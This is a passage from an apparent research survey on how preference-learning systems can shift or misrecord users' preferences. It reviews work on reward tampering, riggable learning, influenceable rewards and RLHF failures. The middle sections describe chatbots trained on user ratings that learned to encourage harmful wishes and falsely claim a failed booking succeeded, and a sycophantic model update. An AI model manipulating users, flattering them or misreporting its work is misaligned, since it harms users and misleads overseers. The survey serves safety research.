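Each policy on the curved front from the EUBO example has an angle t, with speed 10 cos t and safety 10 sin t, so t runs from 0 degrees for the fastest policy to 90 degrees for the safest. The policy at 45 degrees is best for a user at w = 0.5. The learner starts with a guess of 35 degrees, which is a little too fast for her, and shows her that policy with one on either side. The table gives the logistic model's predictions for β = 1, first without a compromise effect and then with a bonus of 0.4 for the middle policy.

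| Policy shown | Speed | Safety | Share without a bonus | Share with a bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 degrees | 9.1 | 4.2 | 26% | 22% |
| 35 degrees | 8.2 | 5.7 | 35% | 45% |
| 45 degrees | 7.1 | 7.1 | 39% | 33% |

Suppose the learner repeats the question until it knows which policy the user chooses most often, then centres the next question on that policy. Without a bonus, it moves to 45 degrees and stays there, but with the bonus it stays at 35 degrees. A policy at angle t is the best one for a weight of 1/(1 + tan t), so the learner with the bonus records w as about 0.59. If it had started at 55 degrees with the same user, it would have stayed there and recorded about 0.41, even though it isn't rewarded for getting particular answers from her.

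A bonus of 0.4 would hold the learner at any starting point between about 21 and 69 degrees, so it could record anything from 0.72 to 0.28. Placing the policies closer together makes this worse, because the bonus only has to outweigh a smaller difference in utility. If the policies are 5 degrees apart, the learner can get stuck almost anywhere on the front. This assumes that the bonus stays at 0.4 when the policies are that similar, which may well be wrong.

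### What the illustration depends on

The most important assumption is that the learner uses only which policy won and ignores the shares of the other two. A learner that keeps a probability for every possible weight would use all the answers. It would do much better in this example, because the bonus takes choices from the policies on both sides and most of the distortion cancels out. Fitting the logistic model to the shares in the last column gives a weight of 0.51. The next question would be centred on about 43 degrees, and later ones would bring the estimate still closer to 0.5.

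Tracking the full uncertainty does not help in the same way if the display always favours one side, as a decoy beside Fast does, because no opposite error cancels the bonus.

The learner gets stuck at 35 degrees when it collects many answers before it moves, perhaps by pooling them across similar users, and then keeps only the winner. If it recentred after every answer, it would not get stuck, because the user would sometimes pick one of the outer policies. Over many questions, the learner would fluctuate around 45 degrees without favouring either side. The bonus would slow its first step from 35 degrees toward 45 by about 15% on average.

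The size of the bonus is also uncertain. Holding the learner at 35 degrees takes a bonus of 0.11, and the compromise effect that Molter and colleagues measured corresponds to about 0.12. That would barely be enough, and their data were also consistent with no effect.

The bonus is also unlikely to stay constant through a session. *Asymmetric dominance and the stability of constructed preferences* proposes, as a prediction rather than a finding, that people who have chosen an option with a decoy beside it become more certain of what they want and are then less likely to choose a compromise. If this is correct, one context effect could weaken the next.

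### When the user moves as well

In the example so far, the user's preference never changes, and only the record is wrong. Drift could also change what she wants. Suppose each choice moves her own weight a tenth of the way toward the weight for which the chosen policy would be best, and the learner keeps showing the policies at 25, 35 and 45 degrees. Two of the three are faster than the one that suits her, so her choices pull her toward speed even without a bonus for the middle. After 20 answers, her weight would rise from 0.5 to about 0.58 on average.

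A learner that recorded 0.58 at that point would be correct, but her answers alone would not show that she had started with a different preference. The steady rise would look much like the gradual inflation in the laptop-bag simulations, where nobody's preferences had changed.

The rate of a tenth is an assumption. Donkers, Dellaert and colleagues, in *Preference Dynamics in Sequential Consumer Choice with Defaults*, hypothesise that defaults weaken the way one choice can spill over into later, related ones, because accepting a preselected option is more passive than choosing one. If so, when a learner preselects its current best guess, more users would accept the guess, but accepting it would do less to shape their next answers.

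### What is known and what is conjecture

People's choices can be deliberately steered. Dezfouli and colleagues influenced people's choices in three tasks with limited means, and Häubl and Murray changed how much weight people gave to product attributes. The claim that a learner could also steer a user's choice between policies is an inference from these results. It is strongest when the learner controls which sample runs the user sees, and weaker when the user can read the true scores of every policy.

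Drift remains a conjecture. The effects it depends on have some support, since displays can favour an option and early choices can affect later ones. But the example combines them with a learner that discards useful information, and a better learner would avoid most of the error. The experiment that starts users at opposite ends of the front could test whether the learner is responsible, if it also randomly assigned each user to a learner that recentres on the winner or one that tracks the full uncertainty. If the gap between the two starting points appeared only with the recentring learner, its method would be the cause.

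## When a learner gains from influencing the answers it is trained on

In the drift example, the learner recorded the wrong weight even though nothing rewarded it for doing so. A designer can also reward a learner based on the answers users give. If the learner controls something that changes those answers, reinforcement learning will tend to train it to steer users toward the answers that earn more reward, even if no one intended this.

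### What different rewards favour

Suppose a company's car follows its Fast policy well, because motorways are easy for it, but follows its Careful policy badly, because it brakes clumsily in town. A user gives a trip 9 points if she wants Fast and gets it, 6 if she wants Careful and gets it, and 3 if she gets the policy she does not want. The learner asks her to choose between Fast and Careful, records her choice as her preference and gives her that policy. The learner's reward is the number of points that a user with the recorded preference would give.

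The table shows the averages for a user at w = 0.4, who wants Careful but sometimes picks Fast. As before, β = 1 and the decoy gives Fast a bonus of 0.4.

| Display | She picks Fast | Points by her recorded preference | Points by the preference she arrived with |
|---|---|---|---|
| No decoy | 31% | 6.9 | 5.1 |
| Decoy beside Fast | 40% | 7.2 | 4.8 |

The decoy increases the learner's reward while giving the user less of what she wanted. The increase is about 3βp(1 − p)δ, which is largest at p = 1/2, so the learner gains most from showing decoys to undecided users. If the company waited for her ratings of real trips, it would see the fall from 5.1 to 4.8 and have a reason to drop the decoy. But if the session had lastingly changed what she wants, her ratings would go up, and the company could no longer detect the problem from them.

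Information gain does not reward the learner for getting a particular answer. The formula weights each answer by its probability under the response model. If the model leaves out the effect of a decoy, adding the decoy doesn't change those probabilities, so the question gets the same score with or without it.

That is no longer true if the designer rewards the learner for how certain it is after the answer. Suppose the learner gives a probability of 80% to w = 0.7 and 20% to w = 0.3. If the user picks Fast, the learner's uncertainty falls by 0.44 bits, but if she picks Careful, it rises by 0.27 bits. Training on this reward would favour any display that makes users confirm the current estimate. A reward for predicting the next answer has a similar flaw. The learner can predict a choice between Fast and Careful only half the time at w = 0.5, but 83% of the time at 0.3 or 0.7, so shifting the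 user's w from 0.5 to either value increases the reward.

### Rigging and influencing what an agent learns

In *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020) study agents that learn their goal while acting on it. In their main example, a child can ask either parent which career to pursue, and will adopt the recommended career as a goal. Achieving the goal is worth 10 if it is to become a banker but only 1 if it is to become a doctor, because becoming a doctor is harder.

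They define two properties of such a learning process:

- It is **unriggable** if the reward function the agent expects to learn, averaged over the possible outcomes, is the same whatever the agent does.
- It is **uninfluenceable** if the reward function depends only on facts about the environment, so that the agent's actions can reveal it but not determine it.

In symbols, an uninfluenceable process satisfies

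P(R | h) = Σ P(R | μ) P(μ | h)

where R is a reward function, h is the history of actions and observations, and the sum runs over the possible environments μ.

Suppose a child picks a career by asking one of her parents. If the parents always agree, asking either one reveals the same fact, and the process is uninfluenceable. If each parent is independently equally likely to say "banker" or "doctor", the process is unriggable, because she has a one-half chance of hearing "banker" whichever parent she asks. It is still influenceable, since her choice of parent determines the career whenever the two disagree. If she knows that her mother will say "banker" and her father will say "doctor", the process is riggable, because she chooses her own goal by choosing whom to ask.

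Armstrong and colleagues prove that every uninfluenceable process is unriggable. They also prove a partial converse: if the set of possible environments is large enough, every unriggable process has the same expected reward functions as some uninfluenceable one. Riggable processes can lead to plainly wasteful behaviour. If asking the mother lowers the score by 1 point under both the banker and doctor goals, the best plan is still to ask her, for a total of 9 instead of 1. Armstrong and colleagues show that a process is riggable exactly when some relabelling of its reward functions produces this kind of sacrifice.

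They then trained agents with Q-learning on a small grid, where each step reduced the score by 0.1. When the mother would say banker and the father doctor, the agent walked to the mother before collecting the banker's money and scored 9.5, whereas going straight to the money would have scored 9.9. When both parents would say doctor, the agent asked neither. Its goal stayed half banker and half doctor, so going to the money scored 4.9 by that goal but −0.1 by the correct one.

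In a query session, choosing whether to show Fast with a decoy is like choosing between the parents. If the decoy works, the average recorded preference depends on the display, so the process is riggable. A learner could also, like the second agent, avoid a question whose answer would probably make the record harder to satisfy.

Armstrong and colleagues describe a way to make any learning process uninfluenceable. The agent pursues the reward function it would have learned by following some fixed policy. A query learner could, for example, pursue the preference the user would have reported after a fixed list of questions. The learner would then gain nothing by influencing her, but the fixed list might still contain decoys or a compromise.

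### Why a Bayesian learner expects no shift

*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) uses the term feedback tampering for cases in which an agent influences how people's feedback trains or updates its reward function. In the paper's example, an agent is meant to gather diamonds, but its initial reward function rewards rocks. Visiting the user corrects this. The agent can also step on tiles that turn the reward for rocks or diamonds on or off. The best plan for a standard agent is to turn on both rewards, then collect both rocks and diamonds.

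One of their solutions treats the intended reward function as a fixed unknown and uses feedback only as evidence about it. Altering the feedback then doesn't alter the goal, so the agent's only reason to influence the feedback is to make it more informative. Even this incentive can be harmful, for example if it leads the agent to interrogate the user. A Bayesian learner that estimates w works this way.

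Such a learner cannot expect its beliefs to move in a particular direction. If P(a) is the probability it gives to answer a, then

Σ P(a) P(w | a) = Σ P(a | w) P(w) = P(w)

where both sums run over the possible answers. In the earlier example with equally likely weights of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7, choosing Fast raises the average from 0.5 to 0.59, and choosing Careful lowers it to 0.41. The learner considers the two answers equally likely, so it expects an average of 0.5 after the question. In the terms of Armstrong and colleagues, the process looks unriggable.

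The probabilities in this calculation come from the learner's own response model. Suppose users really are spread evenly over the three weights, but a decoy gives Fast a bonus of 0.4 that the model leaves out. Fast then gets 57% of the choices instead of 50%, and the average recorded weight after one question is 0.512 instead of the 0.5 that the learner's model predicts. If the learner allows every possible weight and repeats the question many times, the error grows toward the 0.05 calculated earlier.

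A learner whose model included the bonus would treat a choice of Fast as weaker evidence. It would record 0.576 after Fast and 0.399 after Careful, and the average would again be exactly 0.5. So the guarantee holds, but only if the response model is right.

Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that this approach is very sensitive to the response model. The agent never observes the intended reward function, so it can't learn from its data how feedback depends on that function, and the designer has to specify the relationship. They also note that the usual assumption that users are rational apart from random errors doesn't describe feedback the agent has tampered with. A response model that omits the decoy effect has a milder form of the same problem.

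Whether the missing bonus creates an incentive depends on how the learner selects questions. If it plans with its own response model, any shift is accidental. If it is trained by trial and error, it does not rely on that model, so it will favour questions with decoys if they earn more reward.

### When near-copies make the less popular output win

An incorrect response model can also reward the wrong behaviour without changing anyone's mind. Xu, Dong and colleagues (2023) show in *RLHF and IIA* how this can happen when a language model is trained on people's choices. In standard RLHF, a reward model learns to predict which of several responses people will choose, and the language model learns to write responses that the reward model scores highly. The reward model assumes the independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA).

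Suppose 60% of people prefer one type of response and 40% prefer another, and nobody cares which version of their favourite type they get. If a query offers two responses of the popular type and one of the other, the two popular responses get 30% of the choices each and the other gets 40%. The logistic model can match these shares only by giving the less popular type a reward that is higher by ln(4/3), or about 0.29. The language model then learns to write the type of response that most people did not want. If the query instead offers one response of each type, the shares are 60% and 40%, and the reward model ranks the types correctly.

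Xu and colleagues prove that this failure is general in a simple model with two types of response. Let p be the share of people who prefer the popular type, and z the probability that the original language model writes it. For queries with three responses, their condition for failure simplifies to

p < (1 + z) / 3

With p = 0.6, training fails if z is above 0.8. So a language model that already writes mostly what people like is at greater risk, because its popular responses compete with each other. More data does not help, because as the data grow, the trained model ends up writing only the less popular type.

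They also tested a reward model on one question, whether Oppenheimer won a Nobel Prize. GPT-3.5 supplied short answers and GPT-4 more informative ones. GPT-4 also simulated the annotators, who chose an informative answer about 70% of the time. When each training query had one answer of each type, the reward model picked the preferred answer in about 70% of new pairs. When each query had one short answer and three informative ones, its accuracy fell below 50%, worse than guessing. The arithmetic is similar to that in the previous example. Three informative answers that share 70% of the choices get about 23% each, less than the short answer's 30%.

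Simulated annotators may treat similar answers as more interchangeable than people do, so this experiment shows how the reward model fails but not how often it would fail in practice. Showing pairs avoids the problem for the standard method but not for others, such as inclusive learning, which is meant to produce each type of answer as often as people prefer it. If there are 10 answers of the popular type and 100 of the other, inclusive learning produces the popular type only 13% of the time, even after training on pairs.

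If the car company's learner pooled answers from many users, it could earn more points by adding near-copies of Careful, even though each user would answer as she wished.

### When the preference itself can change

The solution from Everitt and colleagues assumes that the agent cannot change the intended reward function. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) drop this assumption in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. They add a variable θ for the person's cognitive state, which covers preferences, beliefs and emotions. The system's actions can change θ as well as the outside world, and each value of θ has its own reward function. The same person can therefore score the same action differently at different times, and the designer has to decide which scores count.

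In their main example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories. Bob rates the first exposure at −100, but it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, so he rates each later exposure at +100. A system that maximises the sum of Bob's ratings as he gives them will convert him if it plans more than two steps ahead, even though he would never have wanted this beforehand.

The car company faces a similar decision. Suppose the user wants Careful and will keep wanting it unless the company gives her Fast. Getting Fast even once would make her want it from then on. The table covers ten trips and applies the eight objectives that Carroll and colleagues compare, using the points from the first example.

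| Objective | Preference that scores each trip | Switch her to Fast | Keep Careful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The one she has at the time | 84 | 60 |
| Final reward | The one she ends with | 90 | 60 |
| Initial reward | The one she starts with | 30 | 60 |
| Natural shifts | The one she would have had without the system | 30 | 60 |
| Constrained real-time reward | The one she has at the time, but the system may not alter how it develops | Not allowed | 60 |
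| Myopic reward | The one she has at the time, looking only one trip ahead | 3 | 6 |
| Privileged reward | One that the designer declares correct | 90 or 30 | 30 or 60 |
| Unambiguous desirability | Every one she could have, and none may rate the result below inaction | Not allowed | 60 |

Changing her can give a higher total under both real-time and final reward. Under real-time reward, the total is higher from the third trip onward, when it is 21 points instead of 18. Under final reward, it is higher even for a single trip, because the person she becomes scores everything. Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result for real-time reward in a class of simple cases. If the long-run average after changing the person is higher than the best average without changing her, influence is optimal for any system that plans far enough ahead.

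The other objectives seem to do well in this example, but each fails in others. The initial-reward objective can lock in a preference that the person would have outgrown. A therapy chatbot trained on a patient's initial wishes might encourage unhealthy thinking that he was about to question. This objective can also lead the system to influence the person. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate the life once he had it. A system that serves his initial ambition pushes him into that life and keeps him there. The natural-shifts objective can do the same, and it also prevents the system from helping him improve on the preferences he would have had anyway.

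A myopic system doesn't pursue influence that takes several steps to benefit it, but it also ignores long-term harm. For instance, it may recommend clickbait because its reward includes the immediate click but not the later loss of trust. Privileged reward works only if the designer already knows which preference is correct, and optimizing for that preference can still shift the person's own preferences away from it.

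The constrained objective and unambiguous desirability are the most cautious, and in many of the examples they leave the system with nothing to do. Suppose the car owner wants Careful only because she wrongly believes that Fast is far more dangerous, and a single trip would correct this. Switching her to Fast might then help her, but the points in the table would be the same. Carroll and colleagues likewise argue that the numbers in Bob's case could describe welcome influence if the story were different, so the mathematics alone cannot determine which preference should count.

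Adding a person's ratings from before and after a change assumes that her 9 then means the same as her 9 now, which may not be true. The totals for real-time reward depend heavily on this assumption. Even without a common scale, though, the two preferences would still disagree about which policy is better. Carroll and colleagues use small invented cases to show that each objective can fail, but these cases don't show how often real systems would face such conflicts.

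### A simulated recommender that shifts its own audience

An incentive removed from a learner's formula may remain in the system as a whole. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, study learners that change the data they later receive. A news recommender, for example, can predict clicks more accurately by modelling its audience better or by making that audience more predictable. Krueger and colleagues call the incentive to change the audience hidden if the learner does not act on it, perhaps because its training ignores later effects.

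Researchers tested whether a second layer of training can reveal a learner's incentive to influence the answers it is trained on. They used population-based training, which runs several learners in parallel and regularly replaces the worst 20% with altered copies of the best 20%. This second layer compares results over a longer period than each learner's own training does. In one test, a learner predicts two random numbers that average zero. Predicting more than 0.5 for one of them is a mistake, but it makes the other easier to predict on the next round. Ordinary training learned to predict zero, as intended, while adding the second layer could lead to many mistakes that looked deliberate.

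In a simulated news service, recommenders with the outer layer caused earlier, faster and larger changes in users' interests. They also changed the mix of users more for the same accuracy. Krueger and colleagues designed the simulation so that recommendations would change users, and it therefore shows only that the training method can increase the change. They tried to remedy this by moving learners between copies of the environment so that learners cannot benefit from their own earlier influence. This worked in the simple tests but not in the news simulation.

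A company could add such an outer layer to a query learner without realising it. Suppose the company tries several selection rules, each based on a neutral formula, and keeps the one with the highest recorded satisfaction. If one rule happens to put decoys beside Fast, it will score 7.2 points for the user in the first example, against 6.9 for a rule that doesn't. The company would keep that rule, even though no individual learner was rewarded for satisfaction.

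### Chatbots trained on users' ratings

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a language model that already had safety training, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users simulated by other language models. They repeatedly collected ratings and retrained the model on them in four settings.

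| Setting | What earned good ratings | What the chatbot learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-style talk | Support for a harmful wish, such as taking drugs | To encourage the wish |
| Booking a trip | No mention that the booking tool had failed | To claim success, or discourage the trip |
| Advice on a risky action | A user who had tried it and enjoyed it | To leave out the dangers |
| Political questions | Agreement | To agree even with extreme views |

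Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training. In the therapy setting, Williams and colleagues varied how many users would reward such behaviour. Even when only 2% would, the chatbot learned to recognise them from their descriptions and encourage them, while treating the others appropriately. A learner rewarded for recorded satisfaction could conceivably do something similar, since it gains most from influencing undecided users and hardly anything from influencing those with a clear preference.

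Two attempts to prevent the behaviour had limited success. Mixing safety data into the training data barely reduced the behaviour but improved the chatbot's results on safety tests, which could give developers false confidence. Having another model remove problematic conversations from the training data worked better, though it sometimes led to subtler manipulation.

Williams and colleagues used simulated users, programmed which ones would reward harmful responses, and included hints of this in the users' descriptions. They also call the risky-action setting unrealistic. The experiments show what training does when some users reward harmful responses, but not how many real users would do so.

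In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, within days of its release because the updated model flattered users and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI later said that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that this and other changes had weakened the signal that kept flattery in check. Because several things changed at once, we can't tell from this episode how much the ratings contributed.

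### Influence through answers and through questions

The chatbots influenced people mainly through what they said. They could write almost anything in a response, so they could lie about a booking or leave out a danger. A query learner that shows true scores has much less freedom, because it can only choose which policies to compare and how to display them. But its influence may be harder to spot, since every screen can be accurate.

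None of these training experiments tested a system that chooses preference questions for people whose answers depend on the questions. The agents on the grid learned which parent to ask, or to ask neither, but the parents' answers were fixed in advance. The news recommender chose what users saw but did not ask them to compare policies. The programs that Dezfouli and colleagues trained against human behaviour steered real people, but they were rewarded directly for doing so.

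The booking chatbot came slightly closer to adaptive query selection. One way it learned to discourage trips was to ask a question, such as "are you sure you want to go to New York with this weather?" The question invites the user to reconsider what she wants, and if she changes her mind, the chatbot doesn't have to admit the error. But the chatbot wrote the question freely, and no learner used the reply to estimate a tradeoff.

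A simulation could test the missing case. Researchers would program users to respond to decoys with an assumed strength, then train one selector on recorded satisfaction and another on information gain. The reward would be the cause of the decoy placement if only the selector trained on satisfaction learned to put decoys beside Fast, and if it moved them beside Careful when Careful became the easier policy to perform.

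## Evidence from the human feedback used to train AI systems

Companies that train language models collect very large numbers of human judgements of text, usually ratings of single responses or choices between two. If people work out their preferences while answering, these records should show signs of it, such as the same person giving the same text very different scores. Several studies published in 2026 looked for such signs. They examined judgements of text instead of policies, but someone rating a chatbot's response also faces an unfamiliar option and has to weigh several qualities against each other.

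### Repeated ratings of the same text

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, searched two public datasets for people who had contradicted themselves. In PRISM, about 1,400 people from many countries rated chatbot responses. In PluriHarms, 100 people rated how harmful requests to a chatbot were on a scale from 0 to 100.

Ghafouri and colleagues found 683 pairs of nearly identical items in PRISM that the same person had rated. In 136 of these pairs (20%), the two scores were at least 15 points apart. That overstates the inconsistency, because only 65 of the 136 pairs had the same prompt and the same response both times, and different responses to the same prompt may deserve different scores. In 44 of those 65 pairs, the model was also the same, and the scores differed by an average of 35 points. Ghafouri and colleagues placed these cases on a scale from ratings that reflect no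 preference to ratings that reflect a real one.

| Kind of answer | Example | Cases |
|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude: the person has no opinion | A polite reply to a greeting scored 10, 50 and 100 | 25 |
| Constructed preference: the person judges by whatever stands out | A neutral reply about whether a celebrity is a good role model scored 87 and 54 | 14 |
| Measurement artefact: the person is confused or inattentive | A reply that only repeated the prompt scored 47 and 1 | 4 |
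| Genuine but unsettled preference | A reply agreeing with a political opinion scored 63 and 85 | 1 |

The term non-attitude comes from the political scientist Philip Converse, who found in 1964 that many people gave almost random answers when interviewers repeated a political question months later. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend excluding non-attitudes from training data or giving them less weight. They also recommend interpreting constructed preferences cautiously and fixing the task where artefacts appear.

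Researchers who examined contradictory ratings in PRISM categorized them largely by looking at what people had rated. They classed every contradictory rating of a greeting as a non-attitude, because people have little reason to hold a strong opinion about a greeting. They acknowledge that a missing opinion and a very unstable one could produce the same scores. Because they examined only contradictions, their counts don't show how common each kind of answer is in PRISM as a whole.

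Policy queries can fail to distinguish a user with no opinion from one who is torn, because both choose Fast over Careful about half the time. Their answers differ when one policy is clearly better. With β = 1, a user at w = 0.5 picks Fast over a policy at (5, 1) 95% of the time, while a user who answers at random picks it half the time.

### Two wordings of one request

Nobody in PluriHarms rated the same request twice, so Ghafouri and colleagues compared three pairs of requests that they judged to be equivalent apart from their wording.

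| Subject of the request | Average harm, first wording | Average harm, second wording | People whose scores differed by more than 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems | 79.6 | 64.7 | 24% |
| Finding weaknesses in an app | 48.2 | 49.3 | 22% |
| Education of Goldman Sachs executives | 6.2 | 6.2 | 5% |

Nearly as many people changed their scores sharply for the app as for the reactor. For the app, the changes went in both directions and the average scores stayed almost equal, so adding more raters would reduce this error. For the reactor, the first wording scored 15 points higher on average. This shift resembles the display bonus δ, and more raters would not remove it. However, a single researcher decided which requests were equivalent, and a reader could reasonably see a difference between ignoring a reactor's alarms, as in the first wording, and suppressing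 its automatic shutdown, as in the second.

### Consistent raters and strict raters

Ghafouri and colleagues also measured how consistent each rater was. They calculated how much a person's scores varied within a theme, such as self-harm, and divided this by the variation in random sets of the same person's scores, so a lower ratio meant a more consistent rater. The more consistent half of the raters gave harm scores 13.2 points higher, on average, than the other half.

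Filtering out the inconsistent raters would move the overall average by about 6.6 points, not the 13.2 given in the abstract. The 13.2 points are the gap between two halves of equal size, so removing one half would move the average by half that gap.

According to the abstract, filtering raters also reverses the majority's verdict on 18.6% of requests. In the simulation behind this figure, five randomly drawn raters decided whether a request was harmful, meaning it scored above 50. Drawing them only from the consistent half reversed the verdict on 17 of the 150 requests in PluriHarms, or about 11%. Drawing them only from the inconsistent half reversed it on 11. Together, the two counts come to nearly 19% of requests, which suggests that the 18.6% figure combines the results of two opposite filters.

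The ratio may also penalise careful judgement. Suppose one person rates a question about drug laws at 5 and a request for a drug recipe at 95, while another rates both at 90. The first person's scores vary far more within the theme, even if she would give the same scores next week. Removing people like her would make the labels stricter without making them more reliable. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering improves the models trained on the data.

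A query learner could make a similar mistake by discarding users whose answers fit its response model badly. If the model assumes that users judge a policy by a weighted sum of speed and safety, the discarded users would include those who multiply the two instead, and the remaining data would underrepresent people who want a balanced policy.

### Choices that someone else reversed

In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) tested whether people notice when an experimenter reverses their choice. Petter Johansson and colleagues introduced this method in 2005 with photographs of faces, and called the failure to notice "choice blindness".

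Wu recruited 50 people online, and each compared 20 pairs of chatbot responses from a public training dataset. After half of the choices, a new page showed one response under the heading "You selected this response as the better one" and asked for reasons. For each person, four of these pages showed the response they had rejected. People objected to 18 of the 200 swaps, so 91% went unnoticed or at least unreported.

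The reasons people gave suggest that some of them still had their original choice in mind. In 34.5% of the swaps, the reasons fitted the response the person had really chosen, and in 21% they fitted the one on the screen. Another 35.5% were too vague to match to either. (Language models did the sorting, with manual checks.)

A person who doesn't notice a swap may still have had a preference. She may have preferred one response when she could see both, then forgotten which it was or assumed that the website was right. The swaps do show that people can find reasons for an option they have just rejected, so a fluent explanation is weak evidence of a settled preference. To find out whether the swap changed what people wanted, Wu would have had to offer the same choice again later. In earlier experiments with faces and political questions, which included this kind of follow-up, swaps influenced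 later choices and voting intentions.

The 91% is also not an error rate for training data, because the experiment swapped people's choices after they had made them, and ordinary annotation has no such step. The result is more relevant to a learner that ends a session by showing the user the preferences it has inferred. If it wrongly shows that a user prefers speed, she may well agree and even explain why.

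### How wrong labels can stay hidden

Wu then tested how many wrong labels a reward model can tolerate. The experiment used two language models, with 86 million and 2 billion parameters, and 160,800 pairs of responses. Before training, Wu reversed the labels on a randomly chosen share of the pairs. Wu measured how strongly a model had learned the preferences by its margin, the average amount by which it scored the preferred response above the rejected one in new pairs.

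The smaller model's margin halved when 16.3% of the labels were wrong, and the larger model's halved when 32.6% were wrong. The share of new pairs that the model ranks correctly, which is the usual measure of quality, barely changed. For the smaller model, it fell by 0.9 percentage points with 10% wrong labels, 2.5 points with 20% and 4.5 points with 30%.

The logistic model explains why the two measures give different results. Suppose 90% of people prefer response A to response B, which corresponds to a utility difference of 2.2 when β = 1. If 20% of the labels are reversed at random, only 74% favour A, and the estimated difference falls to about 1.0. A still ranks first, so a measure that counts only correct rankings does not change.

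Random errors therefore weaken the signal long before they reverse it. Wu tested whether this matters in use by having each reward model pick the best of up to 64 responses to a prompt. The more labels Wu had reversed, the less the picks improved on a random response, and with half the labels reversed the benefit disappeared. The corrupted models still gave their picks higher scores as the number of responses grew, so someone watching only those scores would have seen no problem.

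Errors in close comparisons did the most damage. Reversing the labels on the 30% of pairs with the smallest margins nearly destroyed what the model learned, while reversing the 30% with the largest margins left it mostly intact. This is a reason for concern about adaptive learners, which increasingly ask about close pairs as a session goes on. However, Wu reversed every label in the group, whereas a display bonus of 0.4 changes only about one in ten answers when the options are tied.

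### Stated priorities and rewarded features

In *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) used PRISM to compare what people say they want with what they reward. Before using the chatbots, PRISM participants rated the importance of seven attributes, including factuality, creativity and safety. They later rated several models' responses to the same prompt, so Chen and colleagues could estimate how much each feature of a response raised its score.

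Whether people rewarded the attributes they called important depended on how Chen and colleagues measured those attributes. They first used features of the text, such as the number of cautionary phrases as a measure of safety. With these measures, people who called an attribute important rewarded it no more than others did. The average difference was 0.08 rating points for each standard deviation of importance and of the feature, which is indistinguishable from zero. They then measured each attribute by how strongly other participants had perceived it in responses from the same model. The difference rose to 0.93 points and was clearly positive.

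A gap between stated and rewarded preferences can therefore come from a poor measure rather than an unstable preference. In the car example, a user may care a lot about safety and still ignore the learner's safety score if the score counts hard braking while she is thinking of collisions. The learner records how much weight she gives the score, which may have little to do with how much she values safety.

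Response length, which was not covered in the survey, had the strongest link to ratings. Responses one standard deviation longer scored 5.6 points higher. People who had asked for shorter answers in other conversations rewarded length less, so their specific requests predicted rating behaviour that their general priorities did not.

Some results count against the idea that people construct all their preferences on the spot. The survey showed the attributes in random order, and an attribute's position changed its average importance by at most 1.4 points out of 100, with no significant effect overall. The differences between people in how much they rewarded length were also stable.

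Those stable differences were still almost impossible to measure for one person. When Chen and colleagues estimated each person's feature weights separately from two halves of her conversations, the two estimates correlated at only 0.02 on average. Even in simulations where the preferences were stable by design, the correlation was below 0.05, because a typical participant had only six conversations. If a learner gets different weights from two short sessions, the difference therefore doesn't show that the user has changed her mind.

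### An interviewer that adapts its questions

None of the studies described so far in this section used a learner that chose questions based on earlier answers. Participants in PRISM wrote their own prompts, and Wu selected pairs at random. The results show that answers can depend on the wording, the occasion and the measure, but they cannot show what adaptive query selection adds.

In *Social Media Feed Elicitation*, Popowski, Wu and colleagues (2026) came closer to adaptive selection. They asked 400 people to describe a social media feed they would like, then randomly assigned them either to write a second description with the help of written advice or to answer questions that a language model adapted to their earlier answers. Each person rated the top 20 posts in two feeds of real posts, one based on the first description and one on the second.

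| Second description | Preferred the second feed | No preference | Preferred the first feed |
|---|---|---|---|
| From the interview | 48% | 23% | 29% |
| Written with advice | 33% | 37% | 28% |

The interview also affected how people judged the posts. Everyone wrote the first description before being randomly assigned to a group, so the first feeds should have been equally good in both groups. Yet the odds of a higher rating for posts in these feeds were 1.36 times as large among people who had not been interviewed. Popowski and colleagues suggest that the interview made people more exacting.

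Part of the difference may be a contrast effect, since the interviewed group saw the first feed next to a better one. But contrast alone would not explain why even the interview feeds scored no higher than the other group's second feeds in the fitted statistical model.

Some of the interviews seem to have uncovered what people already wanted. One participant asked for sports news. When the interviewer asked which leagues, the participant named four, none of them a soccer league, and later complained that the first feed was mostly about soccer. Another participant wrote two sentences asking for reliable, unbiased news. The final description was about a page long and included penalties for capital letters, too many emojis and missing source links. Some of these details may have come from the language model. Participants could correct the final description, but accepting a detail does not prove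 that they already wanted it.

People's preference for the resulting feed cannot settle the question either, because they may like a feed that matches standards they formed during the interview. The shopping agent that Häubl and Murray tested may have shaped buyers' standards in the same way. The experiment also does not isolate the effect of adapting the questions, because the interview, unlike the written advice, was a conversation, offered examples, and used a language model to write the final description.

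### Language models as stand-in users

Recruiting people is slow and expensive, so researchers often test learners on simulated users. Most of the simulated users in earlier sections followed a formula, but a language model can also act as a user or a judge, and it may have context effects of its own. In 2023, Itay Itzhak and colleagues found that models trained to follow instructions showed a stronger decoy effect than the same models without that training. Those models are now several generations old, but designers still can't assume that a language model will ignore decoys.

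Model judges can also give different verdicts depending on whether they rate responses or compare them. In a 2025 study, Tuhina Tripathi and colleagues added superficial features that these judges tend to favour, such as an assertive tone. This reversed about 35% of the judges' pairwise choices, but only 9% of the verdicts based on separate ratings. Zintgraf and colleagues had argued that people's comparisons are more stable than their ratings, so a designer who tests formats on model judges could choose the wrong one for people.

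Wu also repeated the swap experiment with fifteen language models. Each model chose between two responses and gave its reasons, and the next message calmly referred to the other response as the one it had chosen. Nine of the models went along with the swap in at most 1.5% of cases, and the other six did so in 4% to 33%. People had let 91% of the swaps pass. However, the models had an advantage because their original answer was still in the text they were processing. When that answer contained only the choice and no reasons, one model's rate rose from 1.5% to 52%.

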